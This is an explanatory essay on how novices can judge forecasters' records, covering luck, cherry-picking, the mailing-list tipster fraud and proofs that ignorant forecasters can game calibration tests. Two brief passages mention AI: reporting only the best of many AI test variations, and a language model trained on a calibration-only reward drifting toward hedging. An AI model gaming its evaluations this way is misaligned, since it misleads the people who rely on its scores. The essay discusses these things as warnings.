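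Zweig reports that three-quarters of American stock funds failed to beat the market over the decade to 2015. Some funds do well for several years running, but Mark Carhart found in 1997 that fees and trends shared by many stocks explained almost all of this persistence. The main exception was the continued poor performance of the worst funds. A fund's good record is therefore weak evidence that its manager can pick stocks, although a terrible record is a reason to avoid the fund.

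Companies' track records resemble those of funds more than those of superforecasters. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, which found fewer than 350 whose performance could be distinguished from chance. A company needed at least ten years in the top 10% to be among them. Many case studies of successful firms cover ten years or less, so their subjects may just have been lucky.

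A long winning streak is hard to judge without knowing how often people without skill succeed. Bill Miller's fund beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 15 years in a row. If an unskilled manager has an even chance of beating the index each year, the chance of such a run is 1 in 32,768, and among several thousand managers followed for decades, somebody could well have one by luck. But if only 40% of unskilled managers beat the index in a typical year, the chance is less than 1 in 900,000, and luck seems much less plausible. Few of Miller's investors will have known the true percentage.

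### Choosing among one person's predictions

Someone who guesses twenty coin flips and deletes the misses is left with about ten correct predictions and no wrong ones. Even an honest expert can give a false record when describing past forecasts from memory. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand reports Tetlock's finding that experts routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given once they knew what had happened.

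Forecasters can also avoid misses by being vague or setting no deadline. Harold Camping, the American founder of Family Radio, was unusual among prophets of doom in giving dates, so anyone could see that he had been wrong. According to Better Letter's *Forecasting Follies 2025*, he tentatively predicted the end of the world for 1988, was "more than 99 percent sure" of September 1994, and later settled on May 21, 2011.

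Predictions of financial doom are different, because crashes do happen. If each year has a 10% chance of a crash, someone who predicts one every January has a 65% chance of being right at least once in a decade. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Among the later forecasts Econlib lists, he said in January 2009 that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year near $80. In March he said that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, and it closed above 1,115. Judging whether his famous warning was a fluke would require all his forecasts, not just these misses, because critics can cherry-pick too.

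Audiences do some of the cherry-picking. In a piece from the American radio station WBAA (2012), a journalist recalls interviewing the Marxist economist Richard Wolff, who predicted a crisis much deeper than anyone understood. The journalist did not bother to ask other economists about it. Days later the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and it soon became popular to search the past for apocalyptic predictions that had come true.

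Such searches reward exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Suppose a destructive storm strikes on one day in ten, and nobody can tell which. An honest forecaster says 10% every day, and an alarmist says 90%. Over all days, the honest forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.73. On the storm days alone, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the alarmist 0.01. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the scorer counts the quiet days too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation even when nobody is cheating. A public inquiry that asks only why forecasters gave a disaster such a low probability will find fault with well-calibrated ones.

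Choosing easy questions has a similar effect. Someone who answers only questions on which 95% confidence is justified has a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten. The difficulty adjustments described earlier are meant to correct for this.

Investment firms can test a trading rule on past prices, a procedure called a backtest, and use computers to try millions of variations before showing clients the best. *Reproducibility and statistical overfitting in quantitative finance* (Bailey, 2015) shows how this can mislead, using simple rules about which days of the month to buy and sell. It measures success by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the variability of returns. A program adjusted the rule to fit the S&P 500 from 1960 to 1980, raising the ratio from −0.23 to 1.04. On prices from 1980 to 2013, the same rule scored 0.07.

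Bailey also says researchers should try no more than seven variations of a rule on two years of daily data, and no more than 45 on five years. Beyond that, the best variation can be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1 by luck, even if all of them are worthless. A computer can try far more than 45 variations in a second. Tests of AI systems on past questions can be abused in the same way, by trying many variations and reporting only the best.

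### The last person on the mailing list

A fraudster who knows nothing about the stock market can produce a perfect record by choosing who keeps receiving predictions. The fraudster writes to 1,024 people about a stock, telling half that it will rise in the next week and half that it will fall. The following week, the fraudster writes only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, again telling half that the stock will rise and half that it will fall. After ten rounds and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten predictions, all correct.

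The trick of giving opposite tips to different people appears in fiction as early as Lefevre's *The Tipster* (1901). In a passage quoted on the trading website Daily Speculations, Gilmartin, a failed speculator turned professional adviser, begins by telling ten clients to sell a stock and another ten to buy it. The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes a version with 100,000 e-mails, which leaves about 98 people convinced of the sender's genius. Powdthavee and colleagues note that social media make the fraud easier, because the fraudster can divide followers into private groups that never see each other's messages.

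The last recipient reasons that a guesser would have had only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. Any particular recipient had that same chance of seeing ten correct tips, whether the sender was a fraudster or an honest guesser with a single client. But an honest guesser will probably never produce a perfect record, while the fraudster is certain to produce one for somebody. People with ten correct tips from a stranger are therefore much more likely to be dealing with a fraudster than people who have received one tip. They can't discover this from the letters, since everyone still on the mailing list has seen only successes.

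Luck can produce a perfect record without anyone cheating, if enough people make predictions. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* discusses an octopus that became famous for a perfect record at the World Cup. The chance of calling eight coin flips correctly is one in 256, but millions of people made predictions about the tournament. If 10,000 of them had guessed the results of eight matches at random, about 39 would have had perfect records. Newspapers could have interviewed those 39 and would have had no reason to mention the rest.

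Survivorship can make records misleading even when they seem to cover everybody. Suppose a company runs 1,000 funds, each with an even chance of beating the market each year, and closes every fund that trails. After five years about 31 funds remain, all with perfect records. The company's brochure can list every fund it runs, with true figures, and still mislead investors.

Knowing about this kind of selection does not seem to protect people from it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* tested how hand-picked examples affect bets on a new company by showing people successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a firm founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. Many wrote causal explanations to justify their choice.

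### When a famous success is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction nobody else made may be evidence of poor judgment, even though it seems especially impressive. They reason that because extreme events are rare, people who take all the available information into account seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a promising sign predict them often and so are sometimes right (NYU Stern, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*).

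A forecaster can correctly predict more big hits than a rival and still be less accurate overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the success of new products varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Before each launch, two forecasters see the same market test, which equals the product's true success plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Half the variation in the test results is noise, so the careful forecaster halves each result to get a prediction, while the reckless one uses the result unchanged. If a "big hit" is anything above 2, the careful forecaster predicts one only when the test result is above 4, and the reckless one whenever it is above 2. For a product whose true success is 2.5, the reckless forecaster predicts a big hit 69% of the time, and the careful one 7%. Yet over all products the reckless forecaster's average squared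 error is 1.0, twice the careful one's 0.5.

The conclusion depends on who else is making forecasts. A forecaster whose test has errors half as large would call the same product a big hit 50% of the time and have an average squared error of 0.2. A bold success can therefore come from better information as well as from recklessness. If reckless forecasters greatly outnumber well-informed ones, most bold successes will come from reckless forecasters.

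Denrell and Fang report results consistent with their model from two laboratory experiments and from three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts that professional economists gave to the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) writes in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that, in the experiments, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. In the newspaper data, the analyst who correctly called the largest number of extreme events, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

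Denrell's best-known example is the economist Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. He was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian clothing company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The Wall Street Journal has since congratulated him and four others on their forecasts from January 2024. This counts in his favour, but every panel has a top five, and a novice would need his ranks in all the years between to judge how much it shows.

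A reviewer on the trading website Daily Speculations objects that the researchers used only three old years of newspaper data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, when more were available. This is a serious weakness. Three years contain few extreme events and may all belong to the same phase of the economy, so a forecaster who looked reckless then might have looked wise in 2008.

The reviewer also thinks the main measure is biased. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, then measured how often each person made such forecasts when the outcome was also extreme. This measure correlated with average error at 0.53. The reviewer objects that people who stray far from the average will have large errors anyway. That is probably right, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation that bold people collect both hits and misses, so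 a list of their hits mostly measures boldness. The data do not support Denrell's stronger statement, in the interview, that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all".

A listener may care about more than average error. Someone deciding whether to insure against a crash may accept several false alarms for one timely warning. The useful figure for them is how often a crash followed when the forecaster predicted one, compared with how often crashes happen anyway, and they can't get that from a single famous success.

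### How people react to streaks

In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (2015), the economists Powdthavee and Riyanto tested whether people would pay for predictions that could not help them. They recruited 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin flips. Participants supplied the coins, and a different volunteer tossed the coin in each round. Each participant had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one round. They could pay 10 tokens, from a starting sum of 100 or 300, to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the flip.

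The researchers distributed the envelopes in the same way as the fraudster's letters. However the coins landed, about half the participants would see a correct prediction in the first round, a quarter would see two in a row, and so on. Twenty-three people saw four correct predictions in a row.

The researchers' main analysis left out the 55 participants who bought the first prediction, before they had seen any record. Among the rest, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the next, and the share rose with each additional success, reaching 43% after four. The 43% is rough because it comes from at most 23 people. Among people who had seen a mixture of right and wrong predictions, only 1% to 4% bought in any round. Buyers mostly followed the advice, as 21 of the 29 did in the last round.

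Some of these buyers may have been reasonable, because participants could see that the coins were fair but had not been told where the predictions came from. If a participant starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that some trick makes the envelopes always right, four correct predictions raise that chance to 14%. The fifth envelope is then worth its price if the participant plans to bet more than about 72 tokens.

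Powdthavee and colleagues tested this explanation in their later experiment, with 750 students in Singapore. Among students who had seen four correct predictions, 36% of those given no explanation bought the fifth, compared with 16% of those shown a diagram of how the researchers had divided the predictions among participants. Only 44 people across all the groups saw four correct predictions, so these two percentages are too uncertain to compare with confidence. After three correct predictions, the difference was in the same direction, at 27% and 12%.

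The explanation worked less well when the researchers asked for a donation to charity instead of a payment. After four correct predictions, 90% of those who had received no explanation donated to see the fifth, compared with 45% of those who had seen the diagram of how the record arose. People who had seen a streak donated much more often than people who had seen mixed results, though some donors may simply have enjoyed giving. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some hoped a good deed would keep their luck going.

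### What the remedies can and cannot catch

Registering a prediction in advance means lodging a dated copy where the forecaster can't alter it. This rules out hindsight but doesn't prevent the letter fraud, in which a fraudster sends different predictions to different people before the outcome. The fraud works only because recipients don't see one another's letters, so predictions must be registered publicly, or at least in one place where someone can compare them all. Sealed predictions that the forecaster opens later are not enough, because a fraudster could seal 1,024 different sequences and open only the one that came true.

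A complete log shows the misses a forecaster might otherwise delete, the crash warnings repeated every year, and the quiet days on which an alarmist was wrong. But the log must belong to an identifiable person or firm. Otherwise, someone could open 1,024 accounts on a forecasting website, give each a different set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and abandon all but the one that got every answer right. That account's log would be both complete and perfect. A company can similarly improve its apparent record by closing its weak funds, so investors need a list that includes the closed ones.

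Independent scoring solves the problem of vague claims if the forecaster and scorer agree beforehand on what would make each prediction true. It does not rule out easy questions or a short record. A forecaster can register ten safe predictions, publish every result and have a careful, independent scorer mark them all correct.

None of these three measures shows how many other people were trying. If N people each guess at ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets them all right is

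1 − (1023/1024)ᴺ.

If people guess yes-or-no outcomes by flipping a coin, the chance that at least one of them gets ten right in a row is about 0.1% with one guesser, 62% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. The novice should therefore ask how many advisers, funds or trading rules there were at the start, and how this one came to notice. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had many chances to be fooled by luck, so they required a result that luck would produce only once in 3.5 million tries. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, says that financial analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot adjust for luck in this way.

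A novice who can't find out N can still choose an adviser first and count only the predictions made afterwards. The fraudster's last client would then have an even chance of seeing through him the next week. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher quoted by The Economist, goes further and says the only true test of a trading strategy is whether it works in future. Splitting old data in half is a weaker test because researchers already know what happened in both halves and may, for example, have designed a strategy that avoids bank shares in 2008.

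Waiting for new results can take too long, though. An adviser from the opening example has ten correct calls and a 10% chance of being skilled, and five more correct calls would raise that chance to only about 54%. Those five calls take five weeks with weekly stock tips but five years with annual economic forecasts. The Economist observes that few investors have the patience to wait, and someone choosing a surgeon may not have the time.

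## Whether a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test

The mailing-list fraudster succeeds by showing each person only part of the record. A strategic forecaster knows nothing about the subject and chooses predictions only to pass the test. Such a person can pass some respectable tests however events turn out, even with one audience, a complete public log and an independent scorer. A good record therefore does not always show that the forecaster has a special way of knowing, because a record that someone ignorant could have produced just as easily is no evidence of knowledge.

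### Staying calibrated by correcting past errors

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed testing forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. He showed that someone who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that someone who knows nothing can pass too, whatever the outcomes are. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journal editors rejected the paper at once because the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

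Suppose a tester uses a weaker test, checking only that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, point out that a forecaster can pass by saying 0% on the first day, then 100% after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one. Because each forecast copies the previous day's weather, the average forecast over T days differs from the share of rainy days by at most 1/T. If it rains every other day, starting with the first, this forecaster passes despite being certain and wrong every day, which gives the worst possible Brier score of 1.

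Calibration is harder to fake, because the frequencies have to match at each stated probability separately. No fixed rule can guarantee this, since an adversary who knew the rule could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The observed frequency of rain would then differ from every stated probability by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing partly at random, so an adversary who knows the odds of each forecast still cannot know which one will be drawn.

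*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a method simple enough to run with pencil and paper. The forecaster uses only the levels 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks the error for each level, which is the share of days at that level on which it rained, minus the stated probability. Each morning the forecaster does the following:

1. If some level has an error of zero, or is still unused, forecast that level.
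2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring levels such that it has rained too often at the lower one and too seldom at the higher one.
3. Choose between them at random, giving each level a probability proportional to the size of the other level's error.

The second step always succeeds. Rain cannot follow forecasts of 0% too rarely or forecasts of 100% too often, so the errors must switch from positive to negative somewhere between the two.

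Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, and on 38% of the days when the forecaster said 40%. The first forecast has been 6 points too low and the second 2 points too high, so today the forecaster says 30% with probability 1/4 and 40% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the record at 30% and improve the record at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains. In the long run, the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most 5 percentage points. If the allowed forecasts are one point apart instead of ten, the gap is at most half a point.

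The forecaster never looks at the sky. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting", and it works equally well on a series of unrelated yes-or-no events. They suggest that it makes the good calibration of superforecasters and election websites less mysterious, though they do not think these forecasters hedge on purpose. They reproduce a chart from the website FiveThirtyEight in which 107,962 forecasts of 10% came true 9% of the time. That close match shows excellent calibration, but it is not by itself evidence that the site could tell likelier events from less likely ones.

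Someone who forecasts a range can cheat even more crudely. Suppose an analyst promises price ceilings that will hold 90% of the time. Perdomo and Recht show that the analyst can keep this promise without looking at any prices, by naming an absurdly high ceiling nine times out of ten and an absurdly low one the tenth time.

The guarantees require many forecasts. Hart proves that a strategic forecaster can bring the expected average gap down to 1/N within N³ forecasts, or 1,000 forecasts for a gap of 10 percentage points and a million for a gap of one point. The proof therefore doesn't assure a bluffer with fifty questions of a gap that small. But an honest expert may need about as many forecasts to show good calibration, because chance produces large gaps in short records.

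### Why a cleverer test does not help

A tester could add further checks, such as calibration at weekends or after two days of rain. Alvaro Sandroni, in 2003 and in later work with Wojciech Olszewski, proved that no such check can rule out a forecaster who knows nothing if the test reaches a verdict in finite time and is almost certain to pass an expert who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) states that a strategic forecaster can pass any test of this kind with at least the probability that it guarantees to the expert.

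The argument treats forecasting as a game against nature. Nature picks a law P, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. The forecaster announces a law, perhaps choosing it at random. Call this way of choosing S, and let V(P, S) be the chance of passing. A forecaster who knew P could simply announce it, and would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the small chance that a true expert fails. So for every P there is a good reply:

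min over P of [max over S of V(P, S)] ≥ 1 − ε.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which both sides may randomise. In such games the order of "min" and "max" makes no difference, and therefore

max over S of [min over P of V(P, S)] ≥ 1 − ε.

A single S does well against every P, and the forecaster can work it out from the rules of the test before seeing any data.

The swap is valid here, though not in general. Every child has a mother, Hart remarks, but there is no mother of all children. The swap works because the forecaster can choose at random among many laws, and any sequence of outcomes makes at most a few of them fail the test.

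### Beating a benchmark by a hair

Pomatto gives an example in which the winning strategy is easy to see. The tester chooses a benchmark Q that gives some probability to every sequence of n yes-or-no outcomes. To pass, a forecaster must have given the actual sequence a higher probability than Q did, which seems to require skill.

The strategic forecaster picks one of the 2ⁿ sequences at random, declares it impossible, and scales up all the others. If h is the excluded sequence, the announced probability of any other sequence s is

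P(s) = Q(s) / (1 − Q(h)),

which is larger than Q(s). The forecaster fails only if h occurs. Since the forecaster chose h at random, the chance of that is 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever nature does. With ten outcomes there are 1,024 sequences, so the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

If the benchmark is a fair coin, it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster gives one sequence a probability of zero and each of the others 1/1,023. These forecasts look unremarkable when announced day by day. The forecaster gives the first outcome of the excluded sequence a 49.95% chance, and says 50% every time once events depart from that sequence. The forecaster beats the benchmark on every other sequence, but by only 0.1%, and accepts a small risk that the excluded sequence will occur after being declared impossible.

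An obvious repair is to require a margin, such as passing forecasters only if they gave the actual sequence of outcomes at least 20 times the probability the benchmark gave it. This means beating the benchmark's total logarithmic score by about 3.0. If the outcomes follow the benchmark, the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the benchmark's, P(s)/Q(s), averages exactly 1 whatever strategy the forecaster uses, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time.

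This does not contradict the theorem, because the repaired test does not meet the theorem's second condition. An expert who knows that the coin is fair will say 50% and fail. A novice can often accept this, since an expert who agrees with the benchmark adds nothing to it. It is a more serious problem in fields where nobody can beat chance, because the one adviser who admits this fails along with the bluffers.

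### Four ways to catch a strategic forecaster

Pomatto's general remedy is to rule out some laws of nature in advance. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of rain is the same every day, whatever the weather on other days, and the forecaster must name that chance at the start. The tester compares the forecaster with an invented opponent who starts by treating all chances as equally likely and learns from the data. After r rainy days out of t, the opponent's forecast is (r + 1)/(t + 2). If it then rains on 70 days out of 100, an expert who named 70% gave the actual sequence about nine times the probability that the opponent did. A bluffer who named 50% gave it about 1/430 of the opponent's probability. The bluffer cannot imitate the opponent, because the opponent's forecasts change and the rules allow the bluffer only a constant one.

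Pomatto proves that a set of laws is testable exactly when some blend of them differs enough from every law in the set. He also proves that for a given number of observations and a given risk of failing true experts, some likelihood-ratio test, which compares probabilities in this way, is at least as hard to game as any other test. But somebody has to know which laws are possible, and novices seldom know enough about a field to list them. The real chance of rain changes from day to day, so a test that allowed only constant chances would fail a good meteorologist who said 80% today and 10% tomorrow.

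Another remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts as well as daily ones. A forecaster who gives only daily forecasts never has to say what Tuesday's forecast would have been if Monday had been dry instead of wet. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must use such predictions, conditional on data that nobody has yet seen. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one. The forecaster submits a complete theory at the start. The tester can reject it at any time but may never be able to declare a final pass, so the theorem about verdicts in finite time does not apply.

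The test requires an enormous amount of paperwork, because a complete theory of ten yes-or-no outcomes contains 1,023 probabilities and a theory of thirty contains more than a billion. The guarantee is also modest. Olszewski and Sandroni show only that no strategy makes a bluffer safe on every sequence. They do not claim that a bluffer is likely to fail, and they do not recommend the test. A novice could borrow the idea by asking an economist for two forecasts, one in case the central bank raises interest rates and one in case it does not, but could score only one of them.

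Testing experts against each other is closer to what a novice can do. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes "cross-calibration", which checks calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose that in some months one economist puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and another puts it at 30%. The frequency of rises in those months cannot be both, so if such months keep recurring, at least one of the economists will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. A strategic forecaster tested alongside that expert can pass only by agreeing closely with the expert on all but a finite number of occasions, and fails under all but a "small" set of possible truths, though a set can be small in this topological sense without being improbable.

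This test needs a lot of data, since two forecasters who each use ten probability bands can produce 100 combinations. It also works best when one of the forecasters really is an expert. Bluffers who coordinate their random choices can pass together. If they do not coordinate, then on nearly all sequences, again in the topological sense, a stricter version of the test stops two of them from both passing, but a true expert may fail it.

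Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler comparison, which Feinberg and Stewart describe. The tester multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and prefers the forecaster with the larger product. This gives the same ranking as the logarithmic score. If one forecaster knows the truth, the other is unlikely to win unless their forecasts were close to the truth on all but a fixed number of occasions. This nearly solves the problem facing Goldman's novice, who must choose between two rival experts.

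The comparison can show which forecaster did better, but not that either is an expert. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but if it rains on five days out of ten, the product of the probabilities the first forecaster gave to what happened is about 135 times the second's.

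Rivals must also forecast at the same time, because someone who speaks second can live off the first. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe a copyist who waits for the expert to say 70% and then states how often it rained after the expert's earlier forecasts of 70%. In the long run, the copyist's Brier score beats the expert's by at least the expert's calibration error. Someone who hears several experts first can do better still. Perdomo and Recht give a method that keeps the copyist's average Brier score within

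ln N / (2T)

of the best of N experts after T questions, which is about 0.012 for ten experts and a hundred questions. A client may be perfectly happy with copied answers. But the record then reflects the experts' way of knowing, and the copyist will be lost on any question that they have not answered first.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead treat an expert as someone who may begin as unsure as anyone else but knows how to find out. They restate an older impossibility result that if nobody can learn anything before answering, any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every charlatan. They show that a simple contract can do better when experts can learn. The adviser receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

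Suppose a clinical trial will either succeed or fail. One theory of the treatment gives success a probability of 3/4, and a rival theory gives it 1/4. A specialist can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Advisers who think the theories equally likely, and who have no study, will pay the penalty half the time. The specialist names the outcome that the pilot makes less likely, and pays with probability

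(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8.

Suppose the payment is 45 and the penalty is 100. Without the study, an adviser who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects 45 − 50 = −5, and should refuse. The specialist expects 45 − 37.5 = 7.5 before subtracting the cost of the study, and should accept if the study costs less than 7.5. The client learns something from the adviser's willingness to sign, without having to understand the pilot.

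But a charlatan who is convinced that the first theory is right will also sign, believing that the risk of paying is only 1/4 and the expected gain is 20. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, whatever they believe, so this one deters people who know that they are ignorant but not those who are sincerely deluded. The client also needs a fair idea of what the study costs and how much it helps, and must be able to collect the penalty, which patients usually cannot do with their doctors.

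### How far a novice should worry

All these results concern the worst case. A test counts as manipulable if some strategy passes it whatever happens, and very few human forecasters use such a strategy. Luck and cherry-picking are much more common problems.

The results weaken calibration as evidence of expertise far more than they weaken discrimination. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that methods that only correct past errors often just converge to base rates. Forecasters show knowledge by distinguishing the days when an event is likely from the days when it is not. In an example from *Calibeating*, rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can give a 90% chance of rain after the first wet day and 10% after the second, and will average a Brier score of 0.09 on those days if the pattern holds nine times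 out of ten. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

A strategic forecaster has no general method for getting a good Brier score. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, any strategy has less than a one in 20,000 chance of averaging 0.20 or better over a hundred questions. This does not contradict the theorem, because an expert on fair coins would fail too, but few novices need an expert on fair coins. When events are more predictable than coin tosses, a forecaster may score 0.20 just by giving the base rate, so it is more informative to compare the forecaster with a strong rival who answered the same questions at the same time.

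There is more reason to worry when the source is capable and knows how the test works. A computer can do the bookkeeping behind false calibration in almost no time. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that takes a lot of computation to game, but it protects the tester only against sources without enough computing power. Keeping the test secret helps somewhat, because no strategy passes every day-by-day test at once. Choosing the test at random does not help if the source knows the odds, because a strategic forecaster can prepare for the whole lottery, as Olszewski and Sandroni prove.

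The source does not have to intend any deceit either. Turtel and colleagues trained a language model with its score as the reward, and such training favours whatever raises the score. This is mostly harmless with a proper score, but if the reward were calibration alone, the training would favour hedging.

Hedging also spoils the forecast that the novice wants. Suppose it has rained more than 70% of the time after a source forecast a 70% chance of rain. The source can bring that rate closer to 70% by giving the same forecast on a day when it thinks rain is unlikely. That forecast would mislead someone who planned a harvest around it.

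Foster and Hart suggest checking whether forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones, which would be a sign of hedging. Anyone with a complete log could run this check. But if it became a known part of the test, and honest experts were still almost certain to pass by a fixed date, the impossibility theorem would apply to the enlarged test too.

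## Fields where experts get feedback and fields where they do not

Even a complete and honest record means different things in different fields. Doing no better than a coin toss would be incompetent for a meteorologist predicting tomorrow's rain, but about average for an analyst predicting share prices. Before reading much into a record, a novice should know how well anyone can predict events in the field, whether its experts quickly find out when they are wrong, and whether outsiders can see the outcomes. Fields often have some of these features without the others, although people tend to assume that they go together.

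| What the expert predicts | Can anyone predict it well? | Do experts get quick, clear feedback? | Can a novice see the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A share price next week | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Which newborns in intensive care have an infection | Yes | Yes, from blood tests | Only with the hospital's records |
| Which job applicants will do well | To some extent | Only about those hired | Rarely |
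| World politics in ten years | Hardly | No | Yes, after ten years |

Traders and anyone who looks up the prices can see every day whether the traders were right, but this feedback does not make traders good at prediction. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain that if public information could predict how a share would do, the price would already reflect it. In *How Expert Are the Experts?*, Armstrong (1981) cites the economist Alfred Cowles, who found that an investor following 16 financial advice services or 24 financial publications from 1928 to 1932 would have done slightly worse than the market average.

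Nurses who care for newborns are in the opposite position. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Careful interviews revealed a range of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. A parent who asked one of these nurses how she knew would have learned little. A list of her warnings and the later test results would have shown her skill, but only the hospital could have compiled it.

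### When experience produces skill

Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman, by contrast, had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school indicated that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

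Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions are met. First, the field must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events. Second, the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A field can have high validity and still involve chance. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands but reliably find the better bets. An expert's confidence cannot replace either condition, because people feel equally sure of intuitions that come from skill and of those that don't.

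Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers paid too much attention to the expert and too little to the task. Researchers had found impressive skill in physicists and chess players but flawed judgment in clinical psychologists. His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when they judged things instead of human behaviour, when the task was repetitive and its object did not change, when they could break the problem into parts, and when they got feedback.

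Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A novice should therefore look for a record on the specific task they need done, since a record from the same profession may cover a different one.

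*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. A learning environment is "kind" if the two match, apart from random error, and "wicked" if they differ systematically. A manager who selects staff with a test never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so her experience of the test is incomplete. If the local university then lowers its standards without her knowledge, her experience is also out of date.

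Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician in a New York hospital who was famous for recognising typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues, predicted the disease and was always right. He did not wash his hands between patients, and was spreading typhoid himself. His record could have passed every check described so far, since his predictions were early and precise, other people could confirm them, and luck could not explain so many successes. But he had no special way of knowing who had typhoid. A novice should therefore ask whether an expert could have caused the predicted events. For instance, a stock tipster with enough followers can push up a share's price just by recommending it.

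These accounts largely agree. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Kahneman and Klein ask first whether useful cues exist, while Hogarth and colleagues ask whether past experience matches the present case. Even a kind environment can contain so much random error that nobody predicts well.

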